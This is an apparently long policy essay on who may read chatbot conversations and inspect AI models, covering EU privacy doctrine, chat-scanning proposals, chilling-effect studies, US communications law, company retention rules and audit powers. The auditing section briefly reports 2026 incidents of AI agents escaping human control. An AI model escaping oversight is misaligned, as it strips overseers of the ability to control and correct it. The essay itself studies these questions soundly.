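The legal argument starts from the rule in the EU's Charter that any limit on a right must respect its essence. If a measure destroys the essence, a court doesn't weigh its benefits. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to surveillance in *Schrems* (2015), a case about Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. It held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had struck down a directive requiring the retention of traffic data as disproportionate, but found the essence intact because the directive didn't cover content. The protected core is therefore quite narrow, because a law has to reach the content of communications and apply to people in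 general to compromise it.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) applied the idea to encrypted messages. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to help decrypt the chats of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it could not open those chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. Russian law also made services like Telegram keep the content of all users' messages for six months and gave the security service direct access to those messages. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights and won.

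The judges found the duty to decrypt disproportionate after weighing the interests involved, though campaigners often cite the judgment as a ban on back doors. It works much like a ban, because if helping with one suspect means exposing every user, the facts about the suspect can hardly change the outcome. The judges referred to the essence of a right only when discussing laws that give the authorities general access to content "without sufficient safeguards". That condition leaves room for general access with good safeguards, which the same court had accepted in *Big Brother Watch*.

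Another objection is philosophical. Alexy's formula for balancing rights needs no untouchable core, and he treats the essence of a right as whatever is left once a court has applied proportionality properly. On that reading, the essence rule adds nothing to proportionality. To answer him, the rule's defenders have to identify the core without weighing anything, and the rule in *Schrems* is about as close as a court has come to doing that.

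### The EU's plan to scan private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child abuse that put this core at risk. A court or independent authority could issue a "detection order" against a messaging service if there was evidence of a significant risk that people were using it for abuse. The service would then have to search for known abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. An order could last up to two years, or one year for grooming, and would cover every user of the service.

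The Legal Service of the Council of the European Union, which advises the member states, objected to the orders in April 2023. It accepted that the aim was important but saw a "serious risk" that a court would find that the orders compromised the essence of privacy. An order would require evidence linking the crime to the service, but not to the people whose messages were scanned. Using software that extracts only illegal material would not help, because the software must examine everything to find it. The lawyers also expected offenders to move to services without an order, so orders would have to be extended to those services until nearly all private communication was under permanent surveillance. To scan encrypted messages, a company would have to abandon the encryption, build a back door or search the user's device. Searching for grooming would require checking every user's age.

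The opinion was a warning rather than a ruling, and it acknowledged that the EU court had never directly judged compulsory scanning of content, because no such law existed. It also tested proportionality, in case the court found the essence of the right intact, and found a serious risk of failure on that test too.

According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, the member states' governments eventually dropped compulsory orders from their position in 2025. They turned to voluntary scanning, which a temporary exemption from EU privacy law had allowed companies to do since 2021. Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. A new exemption took effect in the summer and runs until 3 April 2028.

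The new exemption, set out in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), combines a balancing test with fixed limits. Scanning must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and a person must confirm any newly found material before the company reports it. But the exemption excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and audio altogether, however useful scanning them might be. Its preamble also defends confidentiality for victims' sake, because abused children need a secure way to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

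Negotiators are still arguing over the permanent law. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, only for known material, and only with prior approval. At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The two sides' provisional text from June would not require any company to decrypt messages or create access to them, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That protection may be weakening. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to stop explicitly excluding encrypted messages from voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy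 scientists have asked the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

Even if these rules don't cover chatbots, the Bar Association's objection to voluntary scanning is relevant to the companies that run them. The association's president argues that surveilling people under no suspicion doesn't become lawful merely because a company chose to do it.

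### What people stop asking

The behavioural argument is that people who expect to be monitored avoid lawful subjects. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered terrorism-related subjects, including car bombs and the Taliban, chosen from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by nearly 20%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

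In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble declined after June 2013.

Both studies measure what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But neither can show who stopped reading or why. News events can also distort the totals. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before Snowden's revelations, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal, although that would not easily explain a lasting change in trend.

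A chilling effect is also a harm that the proportionality test can take into account. The case for a ban therefore needs the further claim that safeguards don't remove the fear. That is plausible, since someone deciding whether to ask about a symptom or a drug doesn't know whether a reviewer will open that conversation, and a rule that limits reviewers to one chat in ten thousand may not reassure them much. The Snowden studies can't settle whether people respond to the mere possibility of being read or to its likelihood.

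For chatbots, the argument currently relies on analogy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, writes that without privacy protections users "would be chilled", for example from asking how to escape an abusive relationship, but it cites no study. Many users may not be cautious yet because they don't know who can read their chats. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that users typically cannot assess this, and the woman arrested in Florida reportedly treated her chatbot as a diary. If well-publicised arrests make users more cautious, a study like Penney's could use data the companies already have to compare how often people ask about health, sex or the law before and after the arrests.

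### Warrants and privilege for chatbot logs

EFF would let the police search chatbot logs only with a warrant, which in the United States requires evidence against a particular target and a precise description of what they may search. It rejects bulk orders, such as a demand that a company search all its users' records for whoever typed a certain phrase. American courts have begun to rule against some of these orders. EFF also asks companies to fight them in court, warn users before handing over data and publish how many demands they receive. These proposals concern government access and leave open what a company's own reviewers may read.

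Others want conversations with an AI to have a legal privilege like those for conversations with lawyers and doctors. Courts cannot force the disclosure of privileged conversations, even when they are relevant evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for such a privilege since 2025, when OpenAI was resisting demands for its users' chats in a copyright case. That December a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, according to the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. In February 2026 a judge in New York held that the attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with a chatbot, even though he had shared them with his lawyers. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion piece that calls for a chatbot version of America's medical-privacy law, notes that the chatbot's privacy policy allowed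 disclosure to the authorities.

Privilege would protect users less than they might expect. It would stop a litigant from obtaining the conversation but would not by itself stop the company from reading it. Altman's version also has exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society. Existing privileges have exceptions too. A client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime loses the protection, and since the *Tarasoff* case in California in 1976, many American therapists have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. So the analogy with doctors and lawyers would support strict limits on disclosure but also some referrals to the police.

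### The company already has the text

The main objection to applying these arguments to chatbots is that a chatbot company receives the user's messages itself, whereas the carrier of a sealed letter only delivers it. The company's model needs readable text to produce an answer, and many companies also use that text for other purposes. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) reports that six leading American firms feed users' inputs back into their models to improve them. A reviewer can open a flagged chat without breaking any encryption because the company already has the text in readable form.

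The engineering argument therefore largely fails for chatbots as most companies run them today. The stored logs are a target for thieves, but companies would have them even without safety review. Review adds to the risk if a company keeps the logs longer for that purpose. The argument would hold for a chatbot whose conversations the company's own staff could not read. Knodel and colleagues conclude that some designs can process encrypted messages without exposing them to anyone else, for instance by running the model on the user's device. Giving a safety reviewer access to such a system would mean creating a way in, and the warnings of *Keys Under Doormats* would apply in full.

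The legal and behavioural arguments don't depend on encryption. A doctor's receptionist may have the key to the filing cabinet, but patients would still object if the receptionist read their files and rang the police. Similarly, in the opinion of the Council's lawyers, scanning interferes with privacy even if the authorities never look at the results.

### People who plan mass harm

An absolute bar also protects someone who is using a chatbot to plan a massacre. Its defenders reply that careful attackers would avoid a monitored service anyway and could run a freely available model on their own computer, and that the police keep their other methods. The German Bar Association, for example, would allow searches of private messages for known abuse material if a judge orders them against an identified suspect.

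That answer works when the police already have a suspect. But in the Florida case the company's monitoring apparently produced the suspicion, and a judge can't authorise a search for a person nobody has noticed. Some attackers are careless, or confide only in the chatbot. A consistent defender of the ban has to admit that it will occasionally lead to deaths and say that this is worth accepting, as free societies accept that the police don't listen in on every home. The ban could instead lapse when the stakes are catastrophic, as some philosophers allow for other moral prohibitions. But somebody would then have to decide which catastrophes are credible enough, which brings back the weighing the ban was meant to avoid.

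People who hold this view rarely want to forbid all access to conversations. They firmly oppose searching the content of people who have given no cause for suspicion. This narrower position is stronger, but still demanding. Automated systems at OpenAI and Anthropic examine the chats of people who are under no suspicion, so if the rule applied to private companies, it would forbid the first step of their current safety process as well as the human review that follows.

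### Model weights and hazardous material

The engineering argument applies to model weights at least as well as to messages, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. But it is an argument against copying the weights, and auditors can do some of their work on the developer's own servers, although any remote connection carries some risk. A stolen model also wouldn't expose millions of people's private messages unless it helped the thief attack other systems. The case for an absolute ban on inspecting weights is therefore much weaker than the case for a ban on moving them off the developer's servers.

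The idea that a right has a core no benefit can override applies poorly to model weights, since a company's interest in trade secrecy is mostly commercial. It applies better to child abuse images, because the right belongs to the child, whom every further viewing may harm again. Many people would say that no safety test could justify making or sharing such an image. Still, the law already makes exceptions for police investigators and for the clearing houses that receive reports, and Britain's move to authorise testers adds another. Nuclear secrecy has never been absolute, since people with clearance and a need to know have always had access.

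Chilling effects hardly matter for model weights, because members of the public don't confide in them. With hazardous material, they can even count in favour of access, because the ban itself can discourage useful research. A researcher who fears prosecution or a breach of contract may decide not to test whether a model produces illegal images or instructions for a weapon.

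## The view that companies may decide for themselves when to read conversations

Within broad legal limits, most American chatbot companies decide for themselves when an employee can read a conversation. They face no binding proportionality test or fixed ban, and some people think they shouldn't. On this view, a company must give its users clear terms and keep to them, but it doesn't need an outsider's approval before it reads something that looks dangerous.

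### Why leave it to the company

The argument begins with consent. Nobody has to use a particular chatbot, and people who sign up accept terms that allow human review. If they dislike the terms, they can go to a competitor or run a free model on their own computer.

Defenders add that the company is responsible for its service. Its product could help someone write malware or plan a murder, and it would be odd to expect the company to prevent that without looking at suspicious uses. A bar owner doesn't need a warrant to watch the room and throw out a man with a knife. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the companies, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't say in a bar.

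A company can also act quickly. Its software can flag a threat within moments, whereas the police first have to learn of it and then apply for a warrant. The company can change its rules quickly too, as OpenAI did when it loosened its referral criteria after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. But companies aren't always fast. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic took more than three days to call the police.

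Finally, defenders point out that a company acting alone can at most close an account, while a government that reads the same conversation can imprison the person who wrote it. They would rather have an employee without powers of arrest read it first and screen out harmless users such as novelists. This argument weakens once companies refer hundreds of users to the police, because their employees then decide whom the state investigates.

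### What US communications law allows

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, limits the interception of messages in transit. Another, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages that a service holds for its users. The statute restricts what companies may do with communications, but de Mello Barreto lists exceptions that together leave them a lot of room:

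- With the user's consent, usually sought through a privacy policy, a company may read or disclose a message.
- A company may monitor communications in the ordinary course of its business, for example to make the service work.
- It may act to protect its own rights and property, such as when someone attacks its systems.
- It may tell the authorities about a message if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

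In a case like the one in Florida, the company could rely on the exceptions for consent or ordinary business when its software scanned the chat and its staff read it, and on the emergency exception when they called the police. No judge has to approve these steps, and the law doesn't require the company to take them. The Stored Communications Act exempts service providers from its ban on unauthorised access to stored messages, so it limits what a company passes on much more than what it reads.

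All this assumes that the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, which the courts have not settled. Congress wrote it for services that let people send and receive messages, and for services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbots qualify. For over twenty years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also counted search queries, which look much like chatbot prompts, as the content of such communications.

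A chatbot company might argue that it isn't covered because it answers its users rather than carrying their messages. In 2005 a federal court held that taking bookings through its website was not enough for the airline JetBlue to be covered. But a chatbot company would find it harder to deny that it processes data for the public.

The government seems to think that the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent cited it when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template.

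If the Act covers chatbots, a company can't give the police a user's words unless the police have a warrant or an exception applies. If it doesn't, users depend much more on the Constitution and on companies' promises, which vary from one company to another. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of conversations, and it usually tells the user first. According to Pfefferkorn, the policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also mentions subpoenas, which are generally easier to get.

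### Private searches and the police

Since the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private searches, the police don't need a warrant to look again at what a private party found, unless that party was acting for the government. The Supreme Court has given no clear test for this, so the lower courts made their own. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled it to search, and whether the two cooperated.

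Companies have passed these tests easily. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook needed only to state that it had an "independent business purpose" in looking for child abuse images. A chatbot company could say the same about enforcing its usage policy.

The duty to report child abuse material under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A makes the doctrine harder to sustain. Defendants have argued that this duty makes the company a government agent. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and that companies remain "free to choose not to search their users' data".

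A company's freedom not to read conversations helps keep its evidence usable in court. If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for murder plots, defendants could argue that each scan was a government search that required a warrant. Supporters of company discretion can therefore say that such a mandate might undermine the prosecutions it was meant to enable.

The police also may not use a private search to learn more than the company did. Courts disagree about whether a detective does so by opening a file that the company's software flagged but no employee opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that this goes beyond the private search. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it, and the Sixth relied on a finding that Google's system for matching files to known illegal images was reliable. That reasoning would be hard to extend to software that estimates how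 likely it is that someone means to commit a shooting.

The split is awkward for privacy because, in the Ninth Circuit, a company that wants the police to be able to act on its report immediately has a reason to have an employee read the conversation first.

### What users keep after telling a company

Another doctrine threatened to leave chatbot users with no constitutional protection, because everything they type to a chatbot goes to a third party. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned dialled phone numbers, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party.

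The courts have since limited this third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit protected emails held by an internet provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a phone's location, and considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered and whether people could avoid their collection. De Mello Barreto applied those factors to chatbots in 2025. Conversations can be even more revealing than location records, and huge numbers of people have them. But users choose to type each message, which he considered the weakest point in the case for protection.

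A ruling of 29 June 2026 weakens that obstacle. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones near a certain place at a certain time. The Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that police conduct a search when they obtain location data this way, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). *Chatrie* involved only a few hours of data, compared with days or months in *Carpenter*, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out. Okello Chatrie had also opted into Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Asking a chatbot for advice is arguably becoming one of those ordinary things. Pfefferkorn, writing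 before the decision, expected years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

These cases restrain the police but not the companies, which helps the argument for company discretion. An employee's access to a chat is less dangerous if it doesn't also give the police access. But the court in *Warshak* suggested that users might lose their protection if a provider declared that it would inspect and monitor their messages, which is close to what chatbot companies now do. Lu thinks that whether users consent to a search by accepting terms of service depends on how specific and clear the terms are. A company that describes its monitoring candidly may therefore get better consent from its users but weaken their protection against the police.

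### How four companies use their discretion

At all four companies compared, software scans for misuse and employees may read some of what it flags. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions user reports as another trigger. The companies differ more in how long they keep the text and who can avoid review.

Consumers have few choices. Anthropic removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, but its *How long do you store my data?* makes an exception for chats its software has flagged as breaking the rules. The company may keep those chats for up to two years, and the scores the software gave them for up to seven, without requiring an employee to confirm the flag first.

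Users of Google's Gemini app can switch off the Keep Activity setting, but Google may still use human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. With the setting off, Google holds chats in the user's account for 72 hours, according to Notebookcheck. If a reviewer has seen a chat, Google separates it from the account and can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Microsoft stores conversations with its consumer Copilot assistant for 18 months by default, though users can delete them earlier.

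Businesses can negotiate how AI companies retain their data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets out separate rules for them, and OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft also publish such rules. Under the strongest option, zero data retention, the AI company keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request.

| Service | Usual rule | How a business can avoid it | Rule for some advanced models |
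|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer service | Logs last up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm | Apply for zero retention, or for logs without the content | OpenAI can withdraw either option for a particular model and customer |
| Anthropic's developer service | Deletion within 30 days; up to two years for flagged text | Sign a zero-retention agreement | At least 30 days' retention by default, with a temporary exception for eligible customers |
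| Google Cloud | Logs for abuse monitoring last up to 90 days; staff may assess flagged prompts | Ask to opt out of logging | Stricter monitoring of models designated "Advanced AI" |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Monitoring can include human review | Apply for modified monitoring, if eligible | Anthropic's 30-day rule covers its newest models on Microsoft's platform |

The options have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child abuse material, even for customers with zero retention. If it withdraws zero retention to investigate or prevent a severe risk, its staff may read what the software flags. In another arrangement, it keeps encrypted logs that people may not review unless the law requires it. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review when they use one model with looser cybersecurity limits. Microsoft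 acknowledges that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, but it has opted the version of Copilot built into its office software out of that review.

The dispute has mainly been about the newest models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, which ended zero retention for its most capable models. Regulated businesses objected, and Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it was testing a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff see the text.

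Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can store the data in its own cloud account. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can again use the models with zero retention.

Defenders of company discretion can say that the market corrected an intrusive rule in under three months, faster than any court would have. But Anthropic had consulted more than 100 businesses, including some of the largest American banks, and someone who pays a small monthly fee and talks to a chatbot about a divorce can't bargain like that. There is also a sound reason to treat businesses and individual users differently. A bank has a security team that can investigate a warning about an employee, while a warning sent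 to a lone user planning a shooting would tip him off. That difference justifies having someone other than the user read the serious flags, but it doesn't explain why the company needs to keep every flagged chat for up to two years.

### What accepting the terms proves

Critics of this view first argue that users' consent means little, because few people read terms of service and those who do can't negotiate them. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed deep in a long post about mental health that it might refer users to the police. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described an angry reaction. Evidently some people who had accepted the terms had no idea how the company might apply them, though angry posts don't show what most users knew.

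A user's formal consent can also permit purpose creep, in which data collected for one use is put to others that the user would not expect. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. The clause covers detecting harmful content, enforcing the rules, and research on AI safety. A conversation flagged by mistake can therefore be used for research despite the user's opt-out. Many conversations are also partly about someone else, such as a sick parent or an unfaithful husband, who has not accepted any terms.

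One reply is that the argument doesn't have to rest on consent alone. Asking a suspected attacker's permission before each reading would defeat the purpose, so the test is whether users know the general rule. A company could state that rule in a short notice in the chat window instead of a clause in a long policy. Users would then know what they were agreeing to, though some would ask fewer sensitive questions. This reply is better than pointing out that people use email and online banking on much the same terms, which shows only that the practice is common, as critics already know.

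### The company as judge in its own case

Even informed users have to trust the company to decide when reading is necessary, and its interests can bias that decision in either direction. It may read too much, because conversations are useful for improving its products. It may also hand over more than the law requires, as De Mello Barreto warns companies may do when the legal boundaries are unclear.

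A company may also do too little, since reviewers cost money and evidence that it noticed a danger could be used against it. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can consistently claim a legal right to monitor its users and deny a duty to act on what it finds, but that position is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies deserve discretion because they are responsible for preventing harm.

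Defenders reply that the companies take the problem seriously. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Mengyi Xu, a lawyer at Anthropic, said the conflict between safety and privacy is among the hardest problems the company deals with every day. Google's record with geofence warrants is better evidence than a company's own statement. At one point these warrants made up over a quarter of those Google received in the United States, and it eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them. Google used its discretion to protect users from the state before the Supreme Court ruled. But it had also complied with the warrants for years, and users had no say in when it stopped.

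### Reporting what you find

If a company has to report only what it happens to find, it may have a reason not to look. A company that searches must pay reviewers, file reports and risk bad publicity, while one that doesn't search can truthfully say it knew nothing. De Mello Barreto compares two services owned by Meta, which reports the abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds but can't read encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Chatbot companies could also make conversations unreadable to themselves by running models on users' own devices, or by using methods that let a model process encrypted text.

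So far the incentive hasn't stopped the largest companies from looking. OpenAI still searches for child abuse material and reports it, although it could lawfully stop searching. Its reputation with parents, advertisers and politicians presumably matters more to it than the cost. A small company with no public profile might prefer not to know, and defenders of discretion have no good answer to that problem.

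The obvious remedy is to require companies to search, but under *Rosenow* that could make them government agents. Lawmakers could instead require companies to keep certain records, as banks must, and require the police to go through a court to see them. De Mello Barreto thinks such a law might be upheld if it targeted specific dangers, but that blanket monitoring of chatbots would be constitutionally suspect.

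### The European default

Under EU data-protection law, by contrast, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, and can withdraw it. A general clause in the terms of service rarely meets that standard. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* accordingly lists a legal basis for each purpose. If a company relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent, the user can object, and the company must usually stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

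Police access differs too. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which normally requires a judicially authorised order under Irish law before it gives data to the Irish authorities. Police from other countries must use diplomatic or similar channels. The emergency exception still applies.

A European user's chat can therefore reach a human reviewer in much the same way as an American's, and the company still makes the first decision about whether to read it. But the user can demand a legal reason for that decision, and a regulator that rejects the reason can order the company to stop and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

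## The view that regulators and auditors should have access by right

Those who favour access by right would give regulators and auditors the legal power to inspect what a company does, whether or not the company agrees and without having to prove a special need each time. A European regulator can order a company to stop reading its users' chats, but first it has to find out what the company does with them. Anyone who checks whether a model is dangerous faces the same problem.

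Such powers are routine in other industries. American law requires the government to examine national banks every 12 to 18 months. An inspector from the Food and Drug Administration can enter a medicines factory at any reasonable time after showing credentials and a written notice. If the owner refuses, the factory's drugs count as adulterated and nobody may sell them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access that its own employees have, and may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way.

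### Who controls the evidence

Suppose an auditor could examine a model's internal workings only after showing that the model was probably dangerous. The best evidence of danger might be in those workings, or in tests that the company ran but never published, so the auditor would need the results of the audit in order to start it. A standing right of access avoids this problem. It also means that an audit doesn't imply suspicion, because every company is audited.

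A company that can refuse an audit can also influence the terms of any audit it accepts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and what becomes public. If an auditor finds nothing alarming after a week with one version of a model, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the company chose a week and version unlikely to reveal problems.

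This argument gained support in Washington in 2026 because of a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency was welcome but left companies to set its limits, and that audits should be compulsory and independent. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should put independent monitors inside every leading developer. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That is an overstatement, since most large companies pay private firms to audit their accounts, but a listed company can't decline the audit.

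Voluntary access has achieved a fair amount, including much of the testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But a developer can leave an agreement, and it has the most reason to leave when the results threaten a profitable launch.

### What the US Supreme Court has allowed

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, which required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions. Regulations under the Act also required them to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. The Court held that keeping the records was not a search, because they stayed with the bank and the government still needed legal process to see them. The government received the reports without legal process, but the Court held that banks had no unqualified right to do business in secret. De Mello Barreto adds that the law survived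 partly because it covered specific categories of transactions with a clear link to law enforcement.

The Court didn't decide whether reporting domestic transactions violated customers' rights, because the customers who sued hadn't shown that they had made any reportable ones. Two justices in the majority warned that a much wider reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions. The requirement of legal process also protected customers less than it seemed to. Two years later, the Court held in *Miller* that customers couldn't contest a subpoena for their bank records on constitutional grounds, and it took Congress until 1978 to give them some protection.

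*Shultz* therefore offers much stronger support for making a chatbot company keep logs than for letting an official browse them. De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations may need stronger safeguards than bank records did. He suggests software could look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The law could forbid the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a fixed period, and let users sue over improper access.

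The Supreme Court gave inspectors more power in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers asked Joseph Burger, who dismantled cars at his junkyard in Brooklyn, for his licence and his register of vehicles. He had neither, and the officers searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because people who run closely regulated businesses can expect less privacy. A warrantless inspection of such a business is lawful if the government has a substantial interest in regulating it and the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also tell owners what to expect, and limit the time, place and scope of inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

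In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to extend that reasoning to ordinary businesses. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by 5 votes to 4 because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court had recognised only four such trades (selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard) and found nothing in hotel-keeping that posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

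Developing the most capable AI models fits that description better than running a hotel does. But the industry has no long history of close regulation, and a court might not accept that one new statute creates one. Congress could avoid the question by giving AI companies the review that the hoteliers lacked. In principle, this would add little burden for inspectors, because *Patel* doesn't require them to have evidence of wrongdoing, and only a company that objects needs a hearing.

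The practical drawback is delay, and its effect depends on who bears it. If a company can't release a model until the inspectors have finished, it has a reason to cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would create the opposite incentive by letting a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline.

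### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission rights of access to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The Office can also use this power to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording doesn't mention model weights but seems broad enough to include them.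 A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can do less than a nuclear inspector can. It has to give reasons, and when it is checking compliance, it must try to get what it needs from documents before it examines the model, so the right includes something like a necessity test. It doesn't need a judge's approval or the provider's consent. The Act also requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code.

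Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers began. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission has used its powers, because the Act doesn't require it to announce requests and companies that receive them have little reason to publicise them.

Outside evaluators get their access from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company whose model poses systemic risks promises to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. The company may skip outside testing if the model is similarly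 safe to one that has already passed assessment, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

Signatories to the Code promise to give a suitable number of evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable versions, its written-out reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' confidential data. This goes well beyond the usual terms of service. The companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, but they still make the selection, so an evaluator whom every company rejects can't demand access under the Code.

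### Three American bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ over who would have access inside the companies.

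| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | Private auditors and licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Control over release | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and power to block release |
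| Stage | Revised House bill | New Senate bill | House discussion draft |

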